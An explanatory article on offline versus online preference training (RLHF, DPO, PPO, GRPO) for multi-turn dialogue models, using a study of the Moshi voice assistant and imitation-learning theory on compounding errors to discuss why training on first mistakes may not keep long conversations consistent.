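# Offline and online RLHF for multi-turn dialogue: keeping a model's behaviour consistent through long conversations

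## What do "offline" and "online" mean when a dialogue model is trained on feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to give replies that people prefer. Developers apply it after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. A model that has only been pre-trained tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Later stages of training teach the model to answer, and RLHF then shapes how it answers, including its tone and format. Used broadly, the term also covers methods that don't use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and methods in which an AI judge provides the feedback instead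 of people.

In offline training, developers collect replies and judgements once and train the model on that fixed dataset. In online training, the model writes new replies during training, and a judge compares or scores them as they appear. The difference matters especially in dialogue because each reply becomes part of the conversation that the next reply has to fit. In 2025, researchers who trained the voice assistant Moshi offline reported less uniform benefits in longer conversations.

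### Preference pairs and reward models

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is cooking for six on Saturday and that one guest cannot eat nuts. The assistant suggests a mushroom risotto. She likes the idea and asks about dessert. The model writes two candidate replies. Reply A proposes a lemon tart, and reply B proposes an almond cake because it keeps well overnight. A judge who has read the whole exchange marks A as better, though B would be a good answer to the last message alone. The history (everything up to and including the dessert question), the two replies and the judge's mark make up one preference pair.

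Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two replies than to give one reply an accurate mark, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow*. A collection of such choices can then serve to train a reward model, a network that reads a history and a reply and returns a single number. The usual recipe assumes that the probability of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

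P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the lemon tart scores 1.5 and the almond cake 0.5, the predicted probability that a person chooses the tart is σ(1), or about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The trained network can then score replies that no person has read.

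The next step is to train the dialogue model, called the policy, which gives each possible reply a probability. Maximizing the reward model's score alone would be risky, because that model has learned from a limited range of replies and may give high scores to strange ones. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π₀) over replies that the policy writes, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give a reply. If training has doubled the probability of a reply and β is 0.5, the penalty for that reply is 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35 points of reward. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy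 near the replies on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

Even with a penalty, the policy π can move far from the initial policy π₀. Dong and colleagues cite a training run at Anthropic in which the average ratio π/π₀ exceeded e^25, or roughly 72 billion.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same aim, reward minus penalty, and use a known result: for any reward function r, the best policy gives each reply y to a history x the probability π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible reply. But solving the equation for the reward gives r = β ln(π/π₀) + β ln Z, and when one compares two replies to the same history,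 the two Z terms cancel. The policy's own probability ratios can thus take the place of the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss for one preference pair, the number that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln σ( β ln( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β ln( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

in which:

- x is the history;
- y⁺ is the reply that the judge preferred, and y⁻ the other one;
- π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to reply y after history x;
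- π₀(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives it;
- β sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back;
- σ is the same function as above, and ln the natural logarithm.

In the dessert example, the reference model gives the lemon tart a probability of 0.02 and the almond cake 0.04. (These numbers are invented, and real replies have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios enter the formula.) The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. If, after some updates, the policy gives the tart 0.04 and the cake 0.02, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, and their logarithms 0.693 and −0.693. With β = 0.5, the difference inside σ is 0.347 + 0.347 = 0.693. Since σ(0.693) = 0.667, the loss falls to −ln 0.667 = 0.405.

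To reach that loss, the odds of the tart against the cake had to rise fourfold, from 1:2 to 2:1. With β = 0.1, the value in Dong and colleagues' experiments, they would have to rise 1,024-fold. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model, as it does in the penalty. Each pair's effect on the policy also changes during training, in proportion to the probability that the policy's implied scores still assign to the wrong order. In the example, that probability drops from 0.5 to 0.333.

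The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. If the policy halved the probability of both desserts, the loss would stay at 0.693, and the missing probability would move to other replies that no judge had compared. The formula also works the same way whoever wrote y⁺ and y⁻. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage because developers can run DPO on replies from another model. Developers can also run it on replies that the policy has just written, so using the DPO loss does not make a training run offline, even though DPO began as an offline method.

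### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a model, called the policy, on its own recent replies. The policy writes a reply, and a reward model scores it. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected score. The update makes the reply more likely if it scored above the estimate and less likely if it scored below. A clipping rule limits how much a batch of replies can change the policy. PPO uses a lot of memory because, as Dong and colleagues point out, it keeps four models loaded at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model.

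*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. The policy generates a group of replies to the same prompt, and their average score replaces the critic's estimate. In the version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each reply's weight in the update is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four dessert replies with scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the first two get −1 and the last two get +1. If all four had the same score, none would differ from the mean, and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

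### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

In classical reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its situation changes as a result, and it acts again. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes dialogue in these terms. The state is the transcript up to and including the user's latest message, and the action is the model's reply. The user's answer, which depends on the transcript but is partly random, completes the next state. After the last turn, a reward model scores the whole conversation.

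In the dinner example, the model's first action was to suggest risotto. If it had first asked whether anyone else had dietary restrictions, the user might have mentioned a vegan, and the dessert question would have followed a different conversation. A reply's value therefore depends partly on what it leads the user to say.

In standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, prompts come from a dataset, the model answers each one once, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The answer does not affect the next prompt. Specialists call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where each pull is separate from the last.

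Developers can force a long recorded conversation into this shape by treating everything before the model's last reply as one long prompt and training only on that reply. Gao and colleagues describe this as a common approach, and Rafailov and colleagues used it on a public set of multi-turn dialogues from Anthropic. In the dinner example, training would compare the tart with the cake and take the risotto as given.

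This makes the data compatible with every method described above. It also means that no reply is rewarded or penalised for its effect on later turns, and that the policy trains on histories from whichever model took part in the recorded conversations. Gao and colleagues connect the use of recorded histories to covariate shift, a mismatch between the histories in training and those the model encounters in use.

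Tests of dialogue models raise the same issue. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates static evaluation, where the transcript is fixed in advance, from interactive evaluation, where the next message depends on the model's last reply. It classes most benchmarks in the family of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, as static. A dataset can therefore contain many turns and still require only one decision from the model at a time.

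### Four choices behind two words

Researchers disagree on where offline training ends and online training begins. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, distinguish the two by the source of the replies. In their experiments, both kinds of training use the same loss and the same fixed set of prompts, but offline training takes its replies from a dataset, while online training samples them from the current policy. Dong and colleagues call training offline when nobody can consult the judge of the replies again once training has begun. Lanchantin and colleagues define the terms by how many updates pass before the copy of the model that writes the replies receives the latest weights. Training is online if the copy receives them after every update, and offline if it never does.

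Other sources contradict each other on how to classify the same algorithm. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) lists PPO among offline algorithms, while Lanchantin and colleagues list it among online ones. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, Sun (2023) describes RLHF as an online method applied to offline data, because the policy generates new text during training but the human preferences used to train the reward model come from a fixed dataset. His argument works within a single reply, where each new state is the old text plus the word the model has just added. Between turns, the user supplies part of the new state, and developers have no such exact rule for predicting what the user will say.

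It helps to ask four separate questions about any training run.

The first concerns who wrote the conversation history. The earlier assistant turns may come from a person, an older model or the current policy. They can stay fixed even in a training run that generates new replies at every step, as the prompts did in Tang and colleagues' experiments. A dialogue model could therefore go through online training in their sense without ever training on a conversation in which it wrote the earlier replies.

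The compared replies can be newer than the conversation history they follow, because developers can give the policy any transcript as a prompt and sample two new continuations. Replies are on-policy when the current version of the policy wrote them. In Lanchantin and colleagues' offline setting, the model to be trained wrote the replies before training started. Dong and colleagues note that many offline datasets contain replies from other models, often more powerful ones. Two offline baselines may therefore differ a good deal.

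Online training also needs a way to judge each new reply. Sun considers human verdicts on all of them usually too costly, and most online training relies on a substitute. This can be a reward model or a general language model told to pick the better reply. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a method of the second kind, called OAIF. Generating new replies does not by itself add new human opinion. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the preference model that judged the online replies had learned from the same human choices that the offline method used directly.

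Methods also differ in how often they renew the data. Batch-online training, also called iterative or semi-online, falls between never renewing it and renewing it at every update, with the latest policy generating a new dataset for each round. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the current policy generated several replies per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. They then used DPO to train the policy on all the pairs gathered so far. Lanchantin and colleagues tried much shorter intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates.

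The five set-ups in this table are invented. They show how the answers can combine.

| Set-up | Author of the history | Author of the compared replies | Judge | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, old archive | An older model, with real users | The same older model | Paid annotators | Never |
| Offline, own conversations | The policy before training, with volunteers | The policy before training | A language model | Never |
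| Batch-online | An older model, with real users | The latest policy in each round | A reward model | Every two weeks |
| Online, fixed histories | An older model, with real users | The current policy | A language model | Every update |
| Online, whole conversations | The current policy, with a simulated user | The current policy | A reward model that scores whole conversations | Every update |

The second and fourth rows show why a single label, "offline" or "online", is not enough. In the second, training is offline, but the policy learns from conversations that its own starting version had. In the fourth, every reply is new, but the policy is continuing conversations that another model began. The simulated user in the last row is a language model that plays the human side.

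### What each kind of training offers in practice

Training on fixed data is simple and takes relatively little compute. DPO on an existing dataset needs no reward model and no text generation during training, and Rafailov and colleagues note that developers would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting their own. Another team can repeat the run on the same examples. People can also read the data beforehand, correct bad labels and remove private or harmful material, which is harder when the model generates the examples during training.

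Fresh data reflects the model as it changes. If the policy picks up a new habit halfway through training, such as longer answers, that habit appears in the next batch of replies and the judge can mark it down. A fixed dataset may contain no example of it. Dong and colleagues argue more generally that a finite dataset cannot cover all combinations of prompt and reply, and that policies often do badly on the missing ones.

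Online training requires generating and labelling replies again and again, which *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) identifies as the reason iterative DPO is resource-intensive. To train a fairly small model of 8 billion parameters, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 high-end graphics processors, plus at least another 8 just to run the models that generate and score replies. Batch-online training eases the burden somewhat, since many machines can generate the replies for a round in parallel. It also lets people inspect each batch before the model learns from it. Lambert reports that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, although their developers have not published the full details.

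## What happened when a voice assistant was trained on its first problematic replies?

In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) trained the voice assistant Moshi offline, in a single round. They collected its conversations with users, had a language model pick out the bad replies and write better ones, and trained Moshi on the resulting preference pairs. Afterwards, Moshi answered more questions correctly and handled unsafe requests better. People who read transcripts of half-minute conversations also rated it above the earlier version on all three scales, but ratings were mixed for conversations of about 90 or 120 seconds. Wu and colleagues note that their data mostly covered the first problematic reply in each conversation, but they did not test whether this explained the mixed ratings.

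### A model that listens while it speaks

Many voice assistants chain three systems together: one transcribes the user's speech, a text model writes an answer, and a third system reads it aloud. The chain adds delay, loses information such as emotion, and relies on a clean break between speakers' turns. Moshi (Défossez, Mazaré et al., 2024) instead takes in and produces speech directly. It is a full-duplex model, so it listens all the time and at every moment produces either speech or silence. It can therefore talk over the user or leave the user waiting, which are mistakes a text chatbot cannot make.

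Moshi works with three parallel streams: the user's audio, its own audio, and a text version of its own words. The text stream has 12.5 steps a second, and each step holds either a text token (a word or part of a word) or a padding token when there is no new word. A pause appears as a run of padding, so the text stream alone shows both what Moshi says and when.

### From live conversations to preference pairs

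Wu and colleagues opened a version called Moshi-Instruct to many users. They asked users not to share personal information but suggested no topics. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribed the users' speech and timestamped each word. The researchers then deleted the users' audio for privacy and removed transcripts with repeated recognition errors.

Next, a text model called Mistral Large 2 judged every reply that Moshi had given. It did so on seven axes:

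- helpfulness;
- safety;
- factual accuracy;
- whether the reply followed the user's instructions;
- tone;
- interruption of the user;
- failure to answer.

On each axis, the judge scored the reply from 0 to 4, gave a written reason, and marked whether the reply was problematic. A simple program also searched for interruptions and long silences, because language models do not always read timestamps reliably. The judge had instructions to assess each reply in light of the turns before it, so a user's complaint about a reply did not count against that reply, although Wu and colleagues mention users' reactions as a valuable signal in live conversations.

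When a reply had bad content, Mistral Large 2 then wrote a better one. It received the conversation so far, the bad reply and the judge's criticism, and had to change as little as possible if the original was worth saving. The example in its instructions corrects the number of ounces in a pound from 17 to 16. The researchers also asked for short, informal and cheerful replies in Moshi's own manner.

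Timing mistakes needed a different correction. If Moshi had interrupted the user, the preferred reply started after the user had finished and kept Moshi's words if they were good enough. If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral Large 2 wrote the preferred reply, and the silence became the rejected one.

Because the users' audio no longer existed, a speech synthesizer recreated their words at the original times. It also generated the new replies in Moshi's voice, with silence on the user's side. Each pair therefore ends with the corrected reply and includes no user response to it.

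The dataset's histories came from conversations between real users and Moshi-Instruct, the model the researchers then trained. Moshi-Instruct also produced the rejected replies, but most of the preferred replies came from another model, which also did the judging. The dataset stayed fixed during training. At the start of training, the histories therefore matched the policy well, apart from the synthetic user voices, and the material from outside the policy was mainly in the preferred replies.

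### Which replies went into the data

Wu and colleagues' basic method for creating first-problematic-reply data was to take the first flagged reply in a conversation and use everything before it as the history. The judge had therefore flagged none of Moshi's replies in that history. The method did not use the rest of the conversation, including any later flagged replies.

They also built a larger dataset in which a conversation with several flagged replies could supply a second pair. For this pair, they sampled one of the later flagged replies and used the conversation up to that point as its history. Suppose the judge flags the third, sixth and ninth replies. The basic method gives one pair, built on the third reply. The larger dataset adds one more, built on either the sixth or the ninth. The second pair's history overlaps with the first's and includes Moshi's original bad third reply.

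The dataset with overlapping histories had 283,740 pairs, of which the researchers used 269,787 for training and 13,953 for validation. A second training set, with unique histories only, had 154,301 pairs. Of these, 57% concerned timing alone, 20% content alone and 23% both. In 82% of the timing-only pairs, Moshi failed to answer in time. These 72,223 pairs made up nearly half the second training set.

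For their final model, the researchers used a smaller mix of 93,490 pairs with far fewer of these silences. By their percentages, roughly a tenth of the pairs were about silence alone. They do not specify how many pairs came from later flagged replies, but they describe their preference data in general as typically focused on the first flagged reply.

### Training on the text alone

The training method was a version of DPO with two changes. It used only the probabilities of the text tokens, and it divided each reply's log-ratio by the reply's length:

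loss = −ln σ( (β/|y⁺|) · ln( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − (β/|y⁻|) · ln( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Here |y| is the length of a reply, and π(y|x) is the probability of its text tokens, given the history and both speakers' audio. The other symbols mean the same as in ordinary DPO, and Wu and colleagues set β to 0.3.

If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, the total log-probability rises by 1 for a 10-token reply and by 4 for a 40-token reply. Ordinary DPO would count the longer reply's change as four times as large. Dividing by length makes both changes 0.1.

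Wu and colleagues left the audio tokens out of the preference loss because including them made training unstable in early experiments. In a later comparison, training on text alone raised the average question-answering score from 36.1 to 39.2, while two ways of including the audio tokens lowered it slightly, to 35.3 and 35.5. The researchers suggest that the audio tokens gave no useful training signal because the preferred replies had better wording and timing but no better sound quality.

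Each run passed over its data only once, but some runs did best about 30% of the way through. The researchers observed overoptimization, where further training on the preference data makes a model worse. Their automatic measurements could also miss faults that were obvious in use, such as noises during silences, so they talked to the models themselves before choosing one.

### More correct answers and longer replies

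The trained model, Moshi-Aligned, improved on all three sets of spoken questions. Its score rose from 25.8 to 30.0 on Web Questions, from 60.3 to 62.3 on Llama Questions and from 22.1 to 25.4 on TriviaQA. The average rose from 36.1 to 39.2.

The average score on two safety tests rose from 70.9 to 77.8. On ALERT, which consists of harmful requests, the score rose from 80.0 to 85.3. On XSTest, it rose from 61.8 to 70.4. XSTest also includes harmless requests that a model should answer, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for the best way to break into a house to steal something. Moshi-Instruct offers tips, while Moshi-Aligned declines and asks if there is another question. The ALERT score rose by 24% in relative terms for requests about kidnapping but fell by 1% for those about drugs.

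The average reply also grew from 20.8 words to 51.4. The researchers counted the words Moshi produced before 20 padding tokens, which amount to a 1.6-second pause if they come in a row.

To find out which data mattered, Wu and colleagues trained separate models on different parts of it.

| Training data | Pairs | Question answering | Safety | Reply length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Moshi-Instruct) | – | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
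| Content mistakes only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Silences only | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| All pairs, unique histories | 154,301 | 39.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| All pairs, overlapping histories | 269,787 | 39.0 | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

Training only on pairs that corrected Moshi's silences produced almost all of the gain. Training only on corrections of content raised question answering by 0.6 points and lowered safety by 3.2. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from teaching Moshi to reply when it would have stayed silent, though the comparison is not quite fair. There were more than twice as many silence pairs, and each also contained a newly written answer from which Moshi could learn content.

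The drawback was that the model trained on silences spoke 88.5 words before a pause, and the researchers describe its rate of speech as "runaway". A test with one question at a time does not penalise this, but in a conversation the user may be waiting to speak.

The training method also affected reply length. Ordinary DPO left replies at an average of 24.1 words, but the question-answering score barely moved, at 36.2, and the safety score reached 75.4. Length normalization probably lets the policy move further from the reference model, much as a smaller β does. With β at 2.0 instead of 0.3, the length-normalized method produced replies averaging 34.5 words and scored 38.2 on question answering and 79.3 on safety. Longer replies therefore explain only part of the gains.

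Wu and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a second version of Moshi with a slightly different voice. The data was off-policy for this model because another version had taken part in the conversations. Safety rose from 66.2 to 77.2, but question answering rose only from 37.2 to 38.2. Replies grew from 19.3 words to 91.3. The model's pronunciation also seems to have worsened. Whisper's error rate when transcribing its speech rose from 3.78% to 5.88%, while for Moshi-Aligned it had fallen from 5.70% to 4.89%.

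Wu and colleagues suspect a mismatch in the conversation histories, because the second model had to continue conversations in a voice that was not its own. In early experiments with a very different voice, training sometimes failed. These results are weak evidence that the source of the earlier turns can matter even when the preference pairs stay the same. However, the effect is hard to separate from other differences between the two versions, and the mismatch they describe concerns the sound of the earlier turns more than their wording.

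### How people rated the conversations

None of these tests involved a multi-turn conversation, so Wu and colleagues asked fluent English speakers from the United States, Europe and Asia to talk to Moshi-Instruct and Moshi-Aligned. Each conversation lasted between 30 seconds and a little over two minutes, and the researchers collected four hours of conversation with each model.

The speakers followed loose scenarios from a spreadsheet, which listed broad topics, such as asking for a film recommendation, and approximate times for changing the subject. Some topics were unsafe, and if the model refused a request, the speakers could try to persuade it to comply.

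Other people then read the transcripts and rated each conversation from 0 to 4 on coherence and flow, engagement, and relevance and helpfulness. Coherence and flow meant that the replies made sense across turns and followed smoothly. Engagement meant that the model seemed lively and encouraged the user to go on, for instance by asking questions. The researchers adjusted for strict and lenient raters and compared 99 conversations per model, grouped by length into about 30, 90 and 120 seconds.

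In the 30-second conversations, Moshi-Aligned scored higher on coherence, engagement and relevance. In both longer groups, it still scored higher on engagement, but not consistently on coherence and relevance. Wu and colleagues describe "more trade-offs" between the three qualities in longer conversations. They say in the lay summary of *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* that the improvements extend to overall conversation quality, but the ratings clearly support this only for the short conversations.

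One of the published transcripts illustrates how a reply can be engaging without helping much. A nervous user tells Moshi-Aligned that they are going to Australia and have never travelled abroad. When the user asks for help, Moshi talks over the request and asks what they plan to do there. The user has to ask again. Moshi agrees to help and asks which cities or regions they want to visit, and the user says they know nothing about the country. After 49 seconds, Moshi's replies have been friendly but have contained no facts about Australia. This is only one short conversation, but a reader could reasonably rate it higher for engagement than for helpfulness.

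The focus on first problematic replies is one possible explanation for the mixed ratings. Several others fit the same results:

- The training data had taught Moshi to speak up. That could raise engagement at any length, while long replies and interruptions became more of a nuisance as the conversation went on.
- Longer conversations left more time for changes of subject and for arguments over a refusal. They may have been harder for reasons other than their length.
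- For these conversations, the researchers ran Moshi-Aligned with a "padding multiplier" of 2, which they chose after trying the model out. The name suggests a setting that makes silence more likely. If so, people rated the effect of training and of this setting together.
- Ninety-nine conversations in three groups make an average of 33 per model in each group, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

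The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so a two-minute conversation could get a low mark for coherence because of trouble in the first 20 seconds. The study therefore does not establish drift, meaning that Moshi-Aligned got worse as a conversation went on. The raters did highlight individual turns with unsafe, false or unresponsive answers, and sorting those turns by their place in the conversation would have helped, but Wu and colleagues report only the scores for whole conversations.

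### Adding later replies to the training data

If the focus on first replies was the problem, adding later ones should have helped, but it made little difference to the average scores. Wu and colleagues' larger training set included a second flagged reply from many conversations and had about 115,000 more pairs than the set of unique histories. With the larger set, the average question answering score fell from 39.8 to 39.0, while the average safety score rose from 77.8 to 78.0. Most of the small drop in question answering came from Llama Questions, where the score fell from 65.3 to 63.0. The researchers conclude that overlapping histories do not substantially increase the scores.

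This result is weak evidence about long conversations, because the tests consist of single questions. A model could have learned to recover from an earlier mistake, or to keep track of a request over several turns, without scoring higher on any test. The two runs also differed in the amount of training, as well as in the position of the replies. The second model was trained on 75% more pairs, in one pass over the data, and the extra training may not have helped, since some runs did best after 30% of a pass.

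In the human evaluation, people talked only with Moshi-Instruct and the model trained on the final mix. A fairer test would have let them talk at length with both a model trained on first replies and one that had also learned from later replies.

Even the longest conversations were short compared with those people have with text chatbots. In the Australia transcript, Moshi gives about eight replies in 49 seconds. At that pace, a two-minute conversation would contain fewer than twenty replies. The results cannot show what happens over an hour, or when a user returns to something said fifty turns earlier.

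### Online training as a proposal

Wu and colleagues did not train any model online either, so they could not compare the two approaches. They give the usual reasons for working offline, which are that scoring new replies takes extra work and PPO is often unstable. They add a reason specific to speech, which is that someone would have to listen to the new replies during training, or a speech-recognition system would have to transcribe them before a text model could judge them. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) later applied reinforcement learning to models of this kind in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*.

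The 2025 study lists online RLHF as future work. The researchers expect that it would let a model improve gradually as new conversations with users come in, and that it could help adjust the timing of replies or adapt the style to a particular user. This would use fresh data from real people, rather than new replies that the policy writes to old histories for a reward model to score. The researchers give the focus on first problematic replies as an additional limitation and say that keeping a model consistent across long conversations needs further work, but they do not claim that online training would be enough to achieve it.

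## Why might training on the first bad reply fail later in a conversation?

Training on first problematic replies could fall short in long conversations because the selection rule leaves out almost everything that happens after a mistake. The trained model may also encounter conversation histories unlike those in its data (covariate shift), and one error may then lead to others. Users may also talk differently to the new model than they did to the old one.

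The support for these explanations varies. Simple arithmetic proves that the rule leaves out most later mistakes, but only experiments can show whether this does harm. The classic theorem on compounding errors is about learners that copy an expert, so it applies to preference training only by analogy. The explanation based on users is a conjecture. There are also good reasons to expect that what a model learns from early mistakes will help it later in the conversation.

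### What the selection rule leaves out

Suppose every conversation has 20 replies, and each reply is bad with probability 0.2, regardless of earlier replies. A thousand conversations then contain about 4,000 bad replies, half of them after turn 10. If developers keep only the first bad reply in each conversation, they get about 988 pairs, because about 12 conversations have no bad reply. The probability that the first bad reply comes at turn t is 0.8^(t−1) × 0.2, which falls by a fifth with every turn. About half the pairs therefore come from the first three replies, and only about 10% from the last ten.

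The expected numbers for 1,000 conversations are:

| Turn | Bad replies | Pairs in the dataset | Conversations with no earlier bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 82 | 410 |
| 11 | 200 | 21 | 107 |
| 20 | 200 | 3 | 14 |

By turn 11, only about 11% of conversations are still free of bad replies, and the average conversation has had two. Yet every training history at turn 11 is free of them, because an earlier bad reply would have ended the search. The dataset therefore contains no example of the model recovering from its own mistake, for instance by withdrawing a false statement or returning to a request it had missed. (A clean history here is one in which the judge flagged nothing. It may still contain faults that the judge overlooked.)

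Real conversations also differ in difficulty, which makes the late pairs less typical. Suppose half the conversations are easy, with a bad-reply rate of 0.05, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.35. The average is still 0.2. Easy conversations produce 12.5% of the bad replies at turn 11 but about 86% of the pairs from that turn, because very few hard conversations get that far without a mistake.

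Adding one more pair per conversation would correct much of this. In the original example, a second pair drawn at random from the later bad replies would raise the share of pairs that come after turn 10 from 10% to about 37%. Each added pair would also have a bad reply in its history. Wu and colleagues built their larger dataset in a similar way, but their single-question tests could not show whether the model had learned to recover.

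### Do earlier mistakes lead to later ones?

The missing examples matter mainly if a model answers worse after a bad reply than after a good one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether this happens with a simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to every word. In each turn, the user named one or more words, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total.

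The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if the model had added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history. Larger models had the same problem, but earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before they answer.

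*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the selection explanation. In one set-up, the history contained a wrong answer from the assistant, and the user asked the same question again without pointing out the mistake. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. With mistakes in the conversation, three commercial models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) performed 38% worse on mathematics and 40% worse on coding. In a separate test on three much smaller models, performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

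Nam and colleagues also trained small models. Ordinary DPO did not solve the problem, and neither did reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that match a known solution. Planting errors in the training histories improved the models' ability to recover by 34–35% compared with ordinary DPO and by 43–60% compared with ordinary RLVR.

This supports the view that a model needs practice with flawed histories. It also suggests that developers can provide that practice without online training, by planting errors in existing conversations. However, the evidence comes mostly from tasks with definite answers and from users who repeat a question word for word. In ordinary dialogue the subject changes, and an early mistake may have nothing to do with the current request.

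*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify 150 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. By its classification, models relied too heavily on their own earlier replies in roughly 14% of turns. In one case, a model invented a fact about a novel and carried it into later turns. In another, a model reused settings from earlier code in code for a different method, where they did not belong. The earlier code may have been fine when the model wrote it, so a judge looking for bad replies could miss the source of the error.

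### Errors that grow with the square of the length

The theory of covariate shift comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few views from the edge. If the program drifts outwards after a small mistake, it sees a view it has not learned to handle and may steer badly again. Researchers call this compounding error. In a conversation, the history corresponds to the view of the road, and the reply corresponds to the steering.

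Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a learner trains only on situations the expert reached, the gap between its performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the probability that the learner makes a mistake in a situation the expert would have reached, and let T be the number of steps. The learner can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with a probability of at most ε at each. After that, it may get every remaining step wrong, making at most T mistakes in all. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T²ε. More generally, if the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

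With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the learner would make 0.2 mistakes on average if errors did not affect each other. The bound allows as many as 4. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the expected number is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

This formula fits a task with two possible outputs, where the learner works out each output from the one before. After a slip, it applies the right rule to the wrong previous output and stays wrong until another slip happens to correct it. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives 1.86 mistakes over 20 steps and 6.42 over 40. Doubling the length more than triples the number of mistakes, whereas independent errors would only double, from 0.2 to 0.4.

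### Labelling the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to deal with this. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself and reaches some situations that the expert never did.
3. The expert marks what it would have done in each of these situations.
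4. The learner trains on all the examples collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

At the end, the developers keep the version that does best on a validation test. In the driving example, the recordings would now include views from the edge of the road and the steering needed to get back.

If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches through its own actions, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 if u = 1 and 0.6 if u = 3. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as 20, and the bound is back to 4. DAgger therefore gives a better guarantee than copying recordings only when the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes fairly quickly. The error rate also means something different in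 each bound, and 1% may be harder to reach in the strange situations a learner gets into.

The Moshi dataset lies somewhere between the two methods. Moshi-Instruct held the conversations and Mistral Large 2 wrote corrections, much as in steps 2 and 3. But the rule excluded everything after the first mistake, and those later histories are the dialogue equivalent of the views from the edge of the road.

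Online training on recorded histories would not expose the model to the situations its own earlier replies lead to, because it generates new replies but keeps the old histories. DAgger also collects new situations by running the current model. REFUEL, the method in *Regressing the Relative Future*, applies a related idea to dialogue.

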